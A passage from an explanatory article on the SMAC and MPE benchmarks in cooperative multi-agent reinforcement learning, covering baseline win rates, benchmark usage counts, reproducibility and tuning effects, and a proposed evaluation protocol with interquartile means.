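| `corridor` (walling off) | 6 Zealots | 24 Zerglings | 30 |

On the symmetric maps, a team that fights a little better than its scripted opponent should win. On the asymmetric maps, the enemy has at least one extra unit, so the team needs more precise positioning and focus fire. Each micro-trick map requires a particular manoeuvre. On `2s_vs_1sc`, for example, the Stalkers have to make the Spine Crawler switch targets whenever one of the Stalkers is badly hurt. On `bane_vs_bane`, successful teams sent their Banelings in first, then attacked with the Zerglings.

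On `3s_vs_5z`, the team has to discover kiting. Stalkers lose to Zealots at close quarters, so they have to shoot, back away while the Zealots chase them, and shoot again. They have to do this for at least 100 steps, and the bonus for winning comes long after the moves that led to it. The 22-map version of the benchmark, by Samvelyan and colleagues, included three maps that differed only in the number of Zealots. QMIX's median win rate was 100% against three Zealots, 95% against four and 31% against five.

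Rashid and colleagues found that QMIX agents needed a recurrent network to kite effectively on `3s_vs_5z` but not to win on `3s5z`. One plausible reason is that agents can't observe their weapon cooldown, so they have to remember when they last fired.

On `corridor`, 24 Zerglings can surround six Zealots in the open. The Zealots have to walk to a narrow passage and block it together so that the Zerglings can't attack from every side. Walking there earns no reward, while attacking right away earns some. In the 2019 experiments, the teams learned to do a fair amount of damage before dying.

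The exploration methods of the time were poorly suited to finding a plan like this. After an early phase, each agent in the value-based methods acted at random 5% of the time, independently of the others. All six agents would act at random at once only about once in 64 million steps, and the plan requires many coordinated steps in a row.

**`2c_vs_64zg`** is difficult because of the number of enemies. There are only two agents, but each chooses among up to 70 actions. They have to use a cliff to delay the Zerglings and kill as many as possible before the rest close in. In 2019, QMIX learned to use the cliff but still lost many fights.

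On **`MMM2`**, units with different jobs have to work together against a larger army. The 22-map version also included `MMM`, where the armies are equal and QMIX won 100% of the time after learning to focus fire and protect the Medivac. `MMM2` requires the same skills, but the enemy has one more Marauder and one more Marine, which leaves much less room for mistakes. With the same training, QMIX's median win rate on `MMM2` was 0%, though the best of 12 runs reached 87%.

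### The 2019 baseline results

Samvelyan and colleagues compared independent Q-learning (IQL), COMA, VDN and QMIX on all 14 maps. They trained each method five times per map, pausing every 10,000 steps to run 32 test episodes without exploration, and took the median of the five runs. The table gives the highest median win rate, in per cent, from the last 250,000 steps, which slightly overstates performance because it is the best of about 25 measurements. The last column shows the focus-fire script, and the bottom row shows the mean over the maps.

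| Map | Difficulty class | IQL | COMA | VDN | QMIX | Script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `2s_vs_1sc` | Easy | 100 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| `2s3z` | Easy | 75 | 43 | 97 | 99 | 90 |
| `3s5z` | Easy | 10 | 1 | 84 | 97 | 42 |
| `1c3s5z` | Easy | 21 | 31 | 91 | 97 | 81 |
| `10m_vs_11m` | Easy | 34 | 7 | 97 | 97 | 12 |
| `2c_vs_64zg` | Hard | 7 | 0 | 21 | 58 | 0 |
| `bane_vs_bane` | Hard | 99 | 64 | 94 | 85 | 43 |
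| `5m_vs_6m` | Hard | 49 | 1 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| `3s_vs_5z` | Hard | 45 | 0 | 91 | 87 | 0 |
| `3s5z_vs_3s6z` | Super hard | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| `6h_vs_8z` | Super hard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| `27m_vs_30m` | Super hard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 49 | 0 |
| `MMM2` | Super hard | 0 | 0 | 1 | 69 | 0 |
| `corridor` | Super hard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Average** | | **31.4** | **17.5** | **53.4** | **65.3** | **19.1** |

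These figures left plenty of room for improvement in 2019, when QMIX was the leading method. Later methods have come close to perfect scores on most of the maps.

QMIX's average lead over VDN came mostly from three of the 14 maps. Summed across all the maps, QMIX's win rates are 166 percentage points higher than VDN's, and `2c_vs_64zg`, `27m_vs_30m` and `MMM2` account for 154 of those points. Without these three maps, the benchmark would have shown the two methods to be nearly equal. VDN did slightly better on `bane_vs_bane` and `3s_vs_5z`.

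COMA did worse on average than the script. Rashid and colleagues attribute this to COMA being an on-policy method, which updates its policy using only recent episodes, while the value-based methods store old episodes and learn from them repeatedly. That can't be the whole explanation, because the PPO variants that later matched QMIX on most of the maps are also on-policy.

Rashid and colleagues also investigated why QMIX beat VDN. QMIX can combine the agents' values in non-linear ways, which let it solve the two-step game that VDN could not. On SMAC, however, the combinations it learned were close to linear for almost the whole episode. When they removed the non-linearity but kept both layers of the mixing network, performance was about the same on `3s5z` and `MMM2` and slightly worse on `2c_vs_64zg`. They concluded that most of the gain came from giving the mixing network the global state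 and from its two-layer design, which was easier to train. QMIX performed well on the StarCraft maps, but the maps hardly tested the non-linear mixing that distinguishes it from VDN in theory.

The difficulty classes reflect how well the algorithms did in 2019, not fixed properties of the maps. Samvelyan and colleagues called a map easy if QMIX won more than 95% of the time. In their 22-map version, QMIX won only 16% on `3s5z` after 10 million steps, so the map was classed as hard. In the final version it won 97%, and the map was reclassed as easy. On `MMM2`, QMIX went from 0% to 69%. For the final version, the researchers trained QMIX more often, after every episode, and summarised the results differently, though these changes may not account for the whole increase. A new method that won 60% on `3s5z` would be far ahead of QMIX's earlier result but well behind its later one.

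WhiRL, the Oxford research group behind the benchmark, warns on its code page, *SMAC*, that results are not always comparable between versions of StarCraft II. The paper used version 4.6.2, and the group tells users of the current SMAC not to compare their results with the published run data.

### PyMARL

Samvelyan and colleagues released SMAC together with PyMARL, a PyTorch framework for training teams of agents. PyMARL includes implementations of IQL, VDN, QMIX, COMA and QTRAN. QTRAN is a value-decomposition method that can represent more value functions than QMIX, but it did badly on the three maps where Rashid and colleagues tested it, apparently because the approximation that makes it practical is hard to optimise.

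PyMARL gave researchers code for the parts of an experiment that did not depend on their new idea, such as storing episodes, running the game, training the networks and measuring win rates. A researcher with a new way of combining agents' values could replace QMIX's mixing network, keep everything else, and run the older methods in the same code for comparison. Rashid and colleagues deliberately kept the framework small, with fewer layers of abstraction than general-purpose libraries and no support for training across many machines.

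In all the baselines, the units in a team share one small recurrent network, which receives each unit's identity number along with its observation. Sharing speeds up learning because every unit's experience trains the same network. It also means that on `MMM2` one network has to act as a healer or a shooter depending on its inputs.

A training run took between 8 and 16 hours on one graphics card of the time, an Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti. Five runs on each of the 14 maps therefore came to between 560 and 1,120 hours for each method.

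## How two benchmarks came to dominate

By 2020, SMAC had become the most popular set of tasks in cooperative MARL, even though it takes far more computation to run than MPE, which came second.

### The count of 75 papers

The main evidence is a hand count by Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022) in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*. They searched a preprint server for phrases such as "Benchmarking MARL", added some papers from reference lists and closed the search on 8 April 2022. They kept peer-reviewed papers in English that dealt only with cooperative MARL, and recorded each paper's methods, environments, scenarios and scores. The 75 papers they kept date from 2016 to 2022 and used 29 environments and 164 scenarios in total.

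| Environment | Papers using it | Share of the 75 papers | Different scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMAC | 37 | 49% | 39 |
| MPE | 33 | 44% | 25 |
| Matrix games | 9 | 12% | – |
| MazeBase | 7 | 9% | 2 |

Matrix games are payoff tables like the coordination game described earlier. MazeBase is a single-agent environment that researchers adapted for teams.

SMAC also accounted for 46.9% of the evaluation data that Gorsane and colleagues collected, and MPE for 20.3%. The other 27 environments made up the remaining third. The average SMAC paper contributed about twice as much data as the average MPE paper, presumably because SMAC papers tend to report results on several maps. The scenario counts are higher than those in the original releases, which had 23 maps (counting those dropped from the final SMAC paper) and nine particle tasks, so researchers must have added or altered many themselves.

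The counts don't show how many papers used both benchmarks, so the share that used at least one could be anywhere between 49% and 93%. Nine of the 75 papers appeared before Samvelyan and colleagues released SMAC in 2019, which lowers SMAC's share for the whole period. Gorsane and colleagues set out to cover all the widely used deep MARL methods, so their sample leans towards influential papers. Because they left out papers on competitive and mixed-motive tasks, the figures describe only cooperative MARL.

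*JaxMARL* (Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) reports from the same data that 50% of the papers used only one environment and another 30% used only two. A paper that uses one environment may still cover many scenarios, but all SMAC maps share one game engine, one observation format and one kind of goal, so testing a method on six of them is still only one kind of test.

In the early years, most researchers tested on tasks they had made for their own papers, or on MazeBase. MPE tasks and StarCraft fights spread from 2017. MPE was the most popular environment in 2019, and SMAC has led since 2020.

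### Usage since 2022

In *How much can change in a year?*, Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues (2023) applied the same standards to extend the database with 29 papers from April to December 2022, drawn from leading conferences including NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML. SMAC was still the most used benchmark by a large margin and MPE was still second, so they concluded that usage had not yet diversified. Two sets of grid tasks, Level-Based Foraging and a robot warehouse, remained underused, although earlier research had found them informative. The main change was that researchers were using fewer of SMAC's easy maps.

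The sample is small and covers a short period, and four of the seven authors had also worked on the first count. New environments take time to appear in published papers. SMACv2, a revised version of SMAC with randomised battles, came out only that year, so the 29 papers give little indication of whether researchers would move to it.

There appears to be no full recount for later years to compare with the 49% and 44%. Recent surveys describe the benchmarks' standing but don't establish how widely they are used now. *A Comprehensive Survey on Multi-Agent Cooperative Decision-Making* (2025) calls SMAC "a standard benchmark" and MPE "a pivotal resource". *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Hady and colleagues, 2025) lists 46 benchmarks, including traffic simulators, robot hands and conversations between language models, but its table compares only their features.

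New methods still rely on the old tasks. In 2026 Yu and colleagues tested *MAGIC* only on MPE, SMAC and SMACv2. *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* (Lee, Na and colleagues, 2026) used SMAC, SMACv2 and Spread to test a method that learns from recorded data without playing new episodes. *Multi-agent Coordination via Flow Matching* (2025) includes five SMAC maps and three SMACv2 scenarios. *Shapley Machine* (2025) studies a newer question, ad hoc teamwork, in which agents must cooperate with teammates they did not train with, and its tests include MPE and four SMAC maps.

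Other recent papers test on a slightly wider range of tasks. *MARPO* (2025) uses SMAC, a football simulator and SMAC-Hard, which has more varied opponents. *Enhancing Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Modelling and Adversarial Exploration* (2025) uses MPE, Level-Based Foraging and the robot warehouse. Some researchers instead seek breadth within the StarCraft family. *Overcoming Environmental Meta-Stationarity in MARL via Adaptive Curriculum and Counterfactual Group Advantage* (2025) describes its evaluation on nearly 20 maps, all in their SMACv2 versions, as one of the most comprehensive to date. These examples show that the tasks are still in use, but not what share of new papers use them.

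SMAC has also shaped the benchmarks built to improve on it. SMACv2 and SMAC-Hard keep the StarCraft battles, as does *HLSMAC* (2025), which is meant to test high-level strategy. Rutherford and colleagues' SMAX imitates the battles without the game engine. One practical reason to stay close to the original is familiarity. Singh and colleagues expected researchers to move to SMACv2 partly because they already understood its interface. Counting each of these as a separate environment would therefore overstate how much the field has diversified.

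### Why researchers took them up

Tasks were scarce before 2019. Samvelyan and colleagues complained about one-off toy problems, and Gorsane and colleagues' data support the complaint. Two existing football tasks, Keepaway and Half Field Offense, required little coordination from most players, according to Samvelyan and colleagues. Another group published games about social dilemmas in 2017 but did not release an implementation. Anyone could download the particle games, which may help explain why those spread.

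The best documented reason for SMAC's success is the code that comes with it. Gorsane and colleagues report that many authors consider SMAC a fair basis for comparison because it includes open-source implementations of the main methods. Researchers seem to have adopted the test procedure along with the code. The most common procedure in the 75 papers was to run 32 test episodes every 10,000 steps, as Samvelyan and colleagues did in 2019.

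It probably helped that SMAC's creators were also leading developers of new methods. Shimon Whiteson, who co-wrote the SMAC paper, also co-wrote 12 of the 75 papers, including those that introduced COMA and QMIX. Each new method from the group gave other researchers another reason to run the same maps. Even so, at least 25 of the 37 SMAC papers came from teams that did not include him.

The maps also suited the methods available at the time. QMIX already won the easy maps almost every time, and Samvelyan and colleagues kept them to check that new implementations worked. The hard maps left room to show an improvement. Gorsane and colleagues likewise say that SMAC's popularity is unsurprising given its range of difficulty. This is a sensible reading of the data, but neither meta-analysis includes a survey of authors about why they chose their benchmarks.

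### Why they stayed

Benchmarks are no longer scarce, as Hu and colleagues' 46 show. Difficulty has also become a weaker explanation for the StarCraft challenge's dominance, because by 2021 the best published win rates on most of the popular maps were close to 100%. But the maps can still separate methods when training is limited. In Yu and colleagues' 2026 experiments, MAPPO won 94.1% of games on `3s5z` but only 54.8% on `corridor`.

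Researchers themselves cite comparability with earlier work as a reason for their choices. Yu and colleagues say they followed the common protocol of earlier MPE papers that used the same kind of extra reward. Lee and colleagues chose the same maps as earlier papers so that the scores would be directly comparable. QMIX appeared in 35 of the 75 papers, and anyone who wants to beat it can check against published SMAC scores. On an unfamiliar task, they would have to tune QMIX themselves and persuade readers that the tuning was fair. However, Gorsane and colleagues found widely different scores for QMIX on the same maps, which makes published scores less useful for comparison.

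Computing cost works differently for the two benchmarks. Rutherford and colleagues measured how fast the original environments run when agents act at random:

| Task | Steps per second | Time for 2 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Spread (MPE) | 83,000 | 24 seconds |
| `2s3z` (SMAC) | 83 | 6.7 hours |
| `27m_vs_30m` (SMAC) | 27 | 20.6 hours |

The last column is calculated from the speeds for one copy of the environment and excludes time spent on learning. Two million steps was the most common training length in the 75 papers. MPE's low compute requirements are a plausible reason to use it, but researchers can't have chosen SMAC for that reason, since Gorsane and colleagues describe it as one of the most computationally demanding environments in the field.

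Limited computing time may instead explain why so few papers add a third benchmark. A researcher who has spent weeks of computing on StarCraft has less left for anything else. *TABX* (2026) similarly argues that testing on several benchmarks is impractical because researchers have to maintain several environments that are often incompatible. *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025) also describes the popular environments as slow. Both papers introduce new environments, as Rutherford and colleagues do, so this explanation helps the case for all three.

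Rutherford and colleagues cut a PPO training run to about 10 minutes on SMAX, 1.5 minutes on MPE and 1 minute on Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. If the computation required had been the main obstacle to testing on more environments, papers should have started to cover more of them once tools like this became available in 2023. The examples from 2025 and 2026 suggest only modest change. Yu and colleagues still ran their StarCraft experiments in PyMARL2, a successor to PyMARL. But a handful of papers is weak evidence, and learning a new library also takes effort.

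Some of the concentration may have little to do with MARL. *DataFinder* (2023), which introduces a system for recommending datasets, reports that in every field studied, more than half of the papers that used a public dataset used at least one of the field's five most popular ones. Nearly half of the robotics papers used a single dataset, KITTI. The paper identified dataset use with automatic rules that favoured precision over completeness, so the percentages are rough.

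Two later reviews found the same pattern using other methods. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) covers 517 papers and 270 datasets, and finds that a small number of the datasets dominate. *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026) reports that relatively few of the 172 datasets in its 204 papers account for much of the reuse. Winning a dataset prize didn't guarantee popularity. Two winners were each used six times, and another only once.

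Other fields also settle on a few favourite benchmarks, so SMAC's particular merits, such as its StarCraft maps and the PyMARL codebase, can't be the whole explanation. Cooperative MARL does look like a strong example of this pattern. The recommender papers used 2.9 datasets each on average, while half of the MARL papers used a single environment. The comparison is loose, however, because one environment can contain dozens of scenarios.

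A benchmark's popularity can also lead more researchers to use it. In *From Pixels to Digital Agents*, a study of more than 2,000 reinforcement learning papers, Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026) write that researchers often choose environments for their popularity instead of their suitability. They say this as background to their study, and about reinforcement learning in general.

Reviewers' expectations are the least documented of the likely causes. Reviewers may ask for SMAC results because every similar paper has them, and authors may include them in advance to avoid the request. Gorsane and colleagues recommend comparing a new method with at least the best published rival, which in practice often means using the tasks on which that rival was tested. The two meta-analyses cover what papers contain, not what reviewers asked for, but researchers could test the idea by searching ICLR's published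 reviews for such requests.

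## The case for keeping a few shared tasks under stricter rules

One response to the dominance of SMAC and MPE is to keep them and change how researchers use them. If every group tests on the same tasks, a reader can compare a new method with an old one without rerunning either. Small, fixed tasks also help explain why a method works, because an experimenter can change only one setting and see how the score changes. On this view, much of the trouble comes from how researchers produce their scores. They train for different lengths of time, tune their own method more than its rivals and choose which maps to report. They would bring the same habits to a new benchmark.

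Gorsane and colleagues, who counted benchmark use in 75 papers and drew up the most detailed set of rules, agree with only part of this view. They defend fixed sets of tasks for researchers who want to take small, precise steps, and they expect it to take many more years to develop methods that generalise to unseen tasks. But they also strongly recommend testing on more than one environment and urge the field to stop relying on SMAC and MPE alone. A researcher can therefore accept their rules without accepting that the two benchmarks are enough.

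### Published scores for the same method

Published win rates for QMIX differ widely on the same map, and Gorsane and colleagues examined `MMM2` to find out why. Different game versions and training lengths caused some of the spread. Scores still differed among papers that matched on these and every other reported detail, so unreported choices must account for some of the gap.

Readers often could not judge how far to trust a score. A third of the 75 papers gave no measure of uncertainty, and many did not report how often or over how many episodes the agents were tested. About 40% of the 2021 papers had no ablation study, which removes parts of a method one at a time to see what each contributes. In the 29 papers from later in 2022, Singh and colleagues found that QMIX's scores had converged only on easy maps such as `8m`. The share of papers reporting their evaluation runs had fallen from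 75% in 2021 to 63%.

*Quantifying Statistical Heterogeneity and Reproducibility in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measured how much published results disagree. The researchers screened 324 studies and kept 22 that reported learning curves for at least four of the five methods in PyMARL. They compared win rates at 2 million steps on five popular maps, for 25 combinations of method and map. For each combination, they estimated $I^2$, the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between studies rather than chance variation within them. $I^2$ was 80% or more in 17 of the 25 combinations. On the easy map `1c3s5z`, QMIX averaged 88% across studies, but the range expected to contain a new study's average extended below 50%.

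The count of 17 somewhat overstates the problem. Independent Q-learning on `MMM2` has an $I^2$ of 93% even though its average win rate is under 1%, because tiny differences produce a high $I^2$ when almost every run fails. The wide range for QMIX on `1c3s5z` is better evidence, since QMIX usually wins there.

The study also gives only limited support to the idea that better reporting would fix the problem. Neither the game version nor a score for how completely each paper reported its methods explained the differences between studies. Publication year explained only about 17% of the variance between studies. The researchers note that their reporting score was crude and that their entry criteria had already selected fairly careful papers.

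### How six maps can erase QMIX's lead

SMAC's code contains 23 maps, and researchers have never agreed on which ones a paper must use. *Overcoming Environmental Meta-Stationarity in MARL via Adaptive Curriculum and Counterfactual Group Advantage* lists earlier papers that used four, six, seven, ten and eleven maps. The 2026 paper on *QSIM*, a method that corrects overestimated action values, uses eight. It describes `3s5z` and `10m_vs_11m` as hard, though the final SMAC paper classifies both as easy.

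To find out how much this freedom matters, Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed the raw data from the original SMAC experiments. Across all 14 maps, QMIX beat VDN and learned faster. When they kept only six maps, a typical number for a paper, with two that they counted as easy, two as medium and two as hard, the two methods performed equally well and VDN learned faster.

The median win rates from the 2019 baselines show how this happens.

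| Map | VDN | QMIX | QMIX's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| `2s_vs_1sc` | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| `5m_vs_6m` | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| `6h_vs_8z` | 0 | 3 | +3 |
| `corridor` | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| `3s_vs_5z` | 91 | 87 | −4 |
| `bane_vs_bane` | 94 | 85 | −9 |
| **Average of these six** | **59.2** | **57.7** | **−1.5** |
| **Average of the other eight** | **49.1** | **71.0** | **+21.9** |
| **Average of all 14** | **53.4** | **65.3** | **+11.9** |

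Four of the six maps barely distinguish QMIX from VDN. Both methods always win `2s_vs_1sc`, almost always lose `6h_vs_8z` and `corridor`, and tie on `5m_vs_6m`. VDN is slightly ahead on the other two. The set also leaves out `MMM2`, `27m_vs_30m` and `2c_vs_64zg`, which account for almost all of QMIX's lead.

A researcher could end up with such a set by accident. Of the 3,003 ways to choose six maps from 14, 462 (15%) leave out all three maps that favour QMIX. QMIX's average lead in those sets is at most about 4 points, while across all sets of six it ranges from −2 to +29 points. The reanalysis doesn't show that anyone picked maps to suit a result, but a reader of a six-map paper cannot rule it out.

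### Tuning against new algorithms

Before training starts, a researcher chooses hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate, the size of the networks and how long agents keep exploring. Between 2020 and 2021, three groups showed that these choices, along with other details of the code, could matter as much as the algorithm. The table gives median win rates, in per cent, on three super-hard maps.

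| Method | Who ran or reported it | `corridor` | `6h_vs_8z` | `3s5z_vs_3s6z` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | Samvelyan and colleagues | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| QMIX | Hu and colleagues, before tuning | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| QMIX | Hu and colleagues, one setting for most maps | 100 | 84 | 75 |
| QMIX | Hu and colleagues, tuned for each map | 100 | 93 | 93 |
| QMIX | Yu and colleagues | 84 | 9 | 83 |
| MAPPO | Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, quoting another group | 0 | 9 | 80 |
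| MAPPO | Yu and colleagues | 100 | 88 | 84 |
| IPPO | Schroeder de Witt and colleagues | 80 | 60 | 90 |
| IPPO | Yu and colleagues | 98 | 84 | 83 |

Training length explains part of the spread, since the 2019 baselines trained for 2 million steps and the PPO studies for up to 10 million. It can't explain the difference between the two MAPPO rows, which both report results after about 10 million steps. On `corridor`, MAPPO loses every game in one row and wins every game in the other.

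That difference affected a scientific conclusion. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that IPPO did much worse when its critics received the full state, and they suggested that the extra information could hinder learning. Yu, Velu and colleagues, in their 2021 study of PPO, found little difference between critics with and without global information. SMAC's global state omits facts specific to each agent, such as its available actions and its distance from other units, so they had added these to the critic's input.

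Some other seemingly minor choices in Yu and colleagues' implementation had large effects. After a unit dies, they replace its critic's input with zeros and the unit's identity number, because otherwise the critic has to evaluate states it rarely sees. They also let all agents share one network. *Supplementary Materials of The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* reports that without sharing, MAPPO's win rate fell from 90.6% to 13.0% on `MMM2` and from 88.3% to 11.4% on `6h_vs_8z`, drops larger than the gains most new algorithms have made over their predecessors.

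Hu, Harding and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, did the same for QMIX. They kept the algorithm and changed its settings one at a time:

- They replaced the usual rule for updating the network weights, RMSProp, with another one, Adam. With several copies of the game running in parallel, this raised the win rate on `corridor` by 100 percentage points.
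- They lengthened the period over which agents gradually stop exploring from 100,000 to 500,000 steps. This added 38 points on `6h_vs_8z`, but a period of a million steps made training collapse.
- They widened the networks from 64 to 256 units, which added 18 points on `3s5z_vs_3s6z`.
- They reduced the store of old episodes from 20,000 to 5,000. A larger store made learning unstable, probably because it holds more outdated experience.

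Hu and colleagues then retested several successors to QMIX, each of which had reportedly beaten it on SMAC. They tuned every method with the same kind of search on two maps, then ran them on nine hard or super-hard maps and a predator-prey game. QMIX averaged 94.9%. Qatten, QPLEX and weighted QMIX, three successors that also learn action values, averaged between 90.5% and 92.7%, and VDN averaged 91.2%. With five runs per method, these gaps are too small to establish that QMIX is the best of the five, but the successors' published advantage disappeared once all the methods had similar settings.

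QMIX's 93% win rates on `6h_vs_8z` and `3s5z_vs_3s6z` required special settings for each map, which is a mild form of environment overfitting. Giving every method an equally large search doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because a search can only find settings that the researcher thought to include. Yu and colleagues gave QMIX as large a search as MAPPO, yet their QMIX won only 9% of games on `6h_vs_8z`, while QMIX with Hu and colleagues' general settings won 84%.

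### What fixed tasks can explain

Hu and colleagues also used SMAC to find out why QMIX does so well there. QMIX assumes that raising one agent's value never lowers the team's, a limit its successors were meant to escape. When the researchers removed this assumption from two actor-critic methods that can work with or without it, both methods learned more slowly on SMAC. They argue that the assumption suits SMAC because most of the reward comes from damage and kills, which can be divided among the agents without creating conflict between them.

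A much smaller task shows when the assumption fails. Two agents each pick one of three actions. They get 12 if both pick the first, −12 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. QMIX learned the wrong values, and its agents scored 0. When Hu and colleagues changed the penalty from −12 to −0.5, QMIX's agents scored 12.

A recent result fits this explanation. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that can represent payoffs QMIX cannot, but reports only a slight difference between the two on `6h_vs_8z` and on SMACv2. The paper attributes this to a nearly monotonic reward in both benchmarks. Defenders of small, fixed tasks have this kind of finding in mind. It also means that SMAC is a poor place to test methods whose main advantage over QMIX is dropping the monotonicity assumption.

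### Near-perfect scores and weak baselines

By 2021, the best published win rates were close to 100% on most popular SMAC maps and between 80% and 90% on the few others, which led Gorsane and colleagues to ask how far the field had already overfitted to the benchmark. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, MAPPO won at least 96.9% of games on 18 of the 23 maps. With 32 test games, 96.9% is one loss, so those maps leave almost no room to show an improvement.

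A new method can still learn faster than an old one, but then the ranking depends on when training stops. MAPPO won 51.6% of games on `MMM2` when trained for as many steps as a rival method, RODE, and 90.6% when trained for longer. *Episodic Memory Temporal Consistency for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares methods on `3s_vs_5z`, `corridor` and `6h_vs_8z`, and reports that MAPPO learns very slowly and finishes far behind. Yu and colleagues reported that MAPPO won 100%, 100% and 88% of games on these maps by the end of training.

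Old baselines also keep doing worse in new papers than they did in 2021. *Cooperative Game-Theoretic Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via the Core* (2025) reports higher win rates for its new method than for MAPPO on five maps where Yu and colleagues' MAPPO had won 100%. In *Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the new method is nearly perfect on `corridor` while the other methods have trouble learning any workable strategy, though tuned QMIX had won every game there four years earlier. Shorter training may explain both cases, so they don't prove that the baselines were badly tuned. *MA-JEPA* (2026) avoids this doubt by using the tuned QMIX from PyMARL2, the code Hu and colleagues released, and listing its settings.

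Replication work outside SMAC supports the same conclusion. *Dispelling the Mirage of Progress in Offline MARL* (2024) studies agents that learn from recorded data, and it found that good implementations of simple methods beat several published methods that had been reported as the best. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports 82,620 experiments with three algorithms on robot hands, drones, traffic lights and power grids. In 9 of the 18 tasks, hyperparameters affected the results more than the choice of algorithm did. Changing only the hyperparameters improved cooperation by 52.6% on average.

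*MARL-BattleGrounds* (2026), a new benchmark with competing teams, reports 84 tuning runs of about 40 million steps each. For QMIX and a relative of VDN, the most useful change was multiplying every reward by ten, which does not affect which behaviour is best. No change tried for the PPO methods helped enough to pass the paper's test.

### The proposed protocol

Gorsane and colleagues propose default rules for any cooperative task:

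| Part of the experiment | Default |
|---|---|
| Training length | 2 million steps for off-policy methods, 20 million for on-policy methods |
| Training runs | 10 independent runs per method on each task |
| Tests during training | 32 episodes every 10,000 steps |
| Final score on a task | Mean return of the best policy found in training, over 320 new episodes, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 |
| Summary over tasks | Interquartile mean with a 95% bootstrap interval, plus further comparisons between methods |
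| Publication | All hyperparameters and code details, computing needs, raw results and code |

On-policy methods such as MAPPO get ten times as many steps as value-based methods because they can't learn repeatedly from old episodes. The two usually take similar wall-clock time. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for V2X Resource Allocation* (2026), a study of how vehicles share radio channels, supports this. Its on-policy methods took about 6.7 times as many steps, but on one 16-agent task they used 13 to 26 core-hours per run, against 18 to 24 for the value-based methods. The 2-million-step default is a convention from SMAC's early years, and Gorsane and colleagues want readers to consider how much computation produced a score when they interpret it.

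The number of runs matters because results vary with the random numbers used in training. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) summarises work by Agarwal and colleagues on a set of Atari games. If researchers compared simple averages over five runs per game, a change that did nothing would look like an improvement more than half the time. The original SMAC experiments also used five runs.

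The 320 final episodes reduce a different kind of noise. A team that wins half its games will often score 9 percentage points too high or too low over 32 games, but only about 3 over 320. Using new episodes also removes the upward bias that comes from picking a policy for its best test result.

Authors should also give every method they compare, including the best published rival, the same computing budget for tuning. An environment's designers, not the authors who use it, should set a minimum list of required tasks and exact instructions for configuring them, so that authors can't choose their own six maps.

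The rules take a lot of computing time on SMAC. Ten runs per map would double the time used in the original experiments, to between 1,120 and 2,240 hours on one graphics card for each method. Faster tasks make the rule easier to follow. *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used 5 runs per scenario on SMACv2 but 20 on a fast version of the cooking game Overcooked.

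### How the interquartile mean works

An ordinary mean can change a great deal because of one or two unusual runs. The interquartile mean (IQM) avoids this by sorting the scores, dropping the lowest and highest quarters, and averaging the rest. For $n$ scores in ascending order, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives the formula

$$\text{IQM} = \frac{1}{n-2k} \sum_{j=k+1}^{n-k} x_{(j)}, \qquad k = \lfloor n/4 \rfloor .$$

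With eight scores, $k$ is 2 and the IQM is the average of the middle four. The win rates below are invented.

| Method | Eight runs, worst to best | Mean | IQM |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 46, 48, 50, 50, 50, 50, 52, 54 | 50 | 50 |
| B | 38, 40, 42, 42, 44, 44, 98, 100 | 56 | 43 |
| C | 0, 0, 50, 50, 50, 50, 52, 54 | 38 | 50 |

The mean ranks B first because of two lucky runs, although B's other six runs are all worse than any of A's. The IQM ranks A above B but gives A and C the same score, even though C fails completely in a quarter of its runs. Those failures would matter to someone who wanted to use the agents for a real job, so it makes sense to report the individual runs as well.

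A stratified bootstrap gives the interval around the IQM. It draws ten runs at random from the ten on each map, allowing repeats, and recalculates the IQM. It does this thousands of times, and the interval covers the middle 95% of the results. The bootstrap is stratified because every map contributes the same number of runs. The protocol also includes the probability of improvement, which is the chance that a random run of one method beats a random run of another on the same task.

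None of this corrects for a bad choice of maps. The IQM of the 14 median win rates from 2019 is 76.5 for QMIX and 56.8 for VDN, which increases QMIX's lead from 12 points to 20. On Gorsane and colleagues' six maps, VDN is ahead, with an IQM of 63.8 to QMIX's 61.3.

The rescaling has a weakness too. On each task, the worst method in the comparison gets 0 and the best gets 1. If two methods have returns of 10 and 12, they score 0 and 1. Adding a third method with a return of 2 raises the first method's score to 0.8, though its return is still 10. Rescaled scores from different papers are therefore not comparable, which weakens one of the main reasons for having common tasks. The raw returns and win rates that the protocol also requires don't have this problem.

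Some MARL researchers have taken up these tools. *SACHI* (2026) reports the IQM with bootstrap intervals and describes comparisons on single tasks as informative but fragile. *Rethinking Ratio-Based Trust Regions for Policy Optimization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports bootstrap intervals and the probability of improvement. Adoption is far from complete, and *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) still lists inconsistent baselines and large differences between implementations among the field's problems.

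### The limits of better statistics

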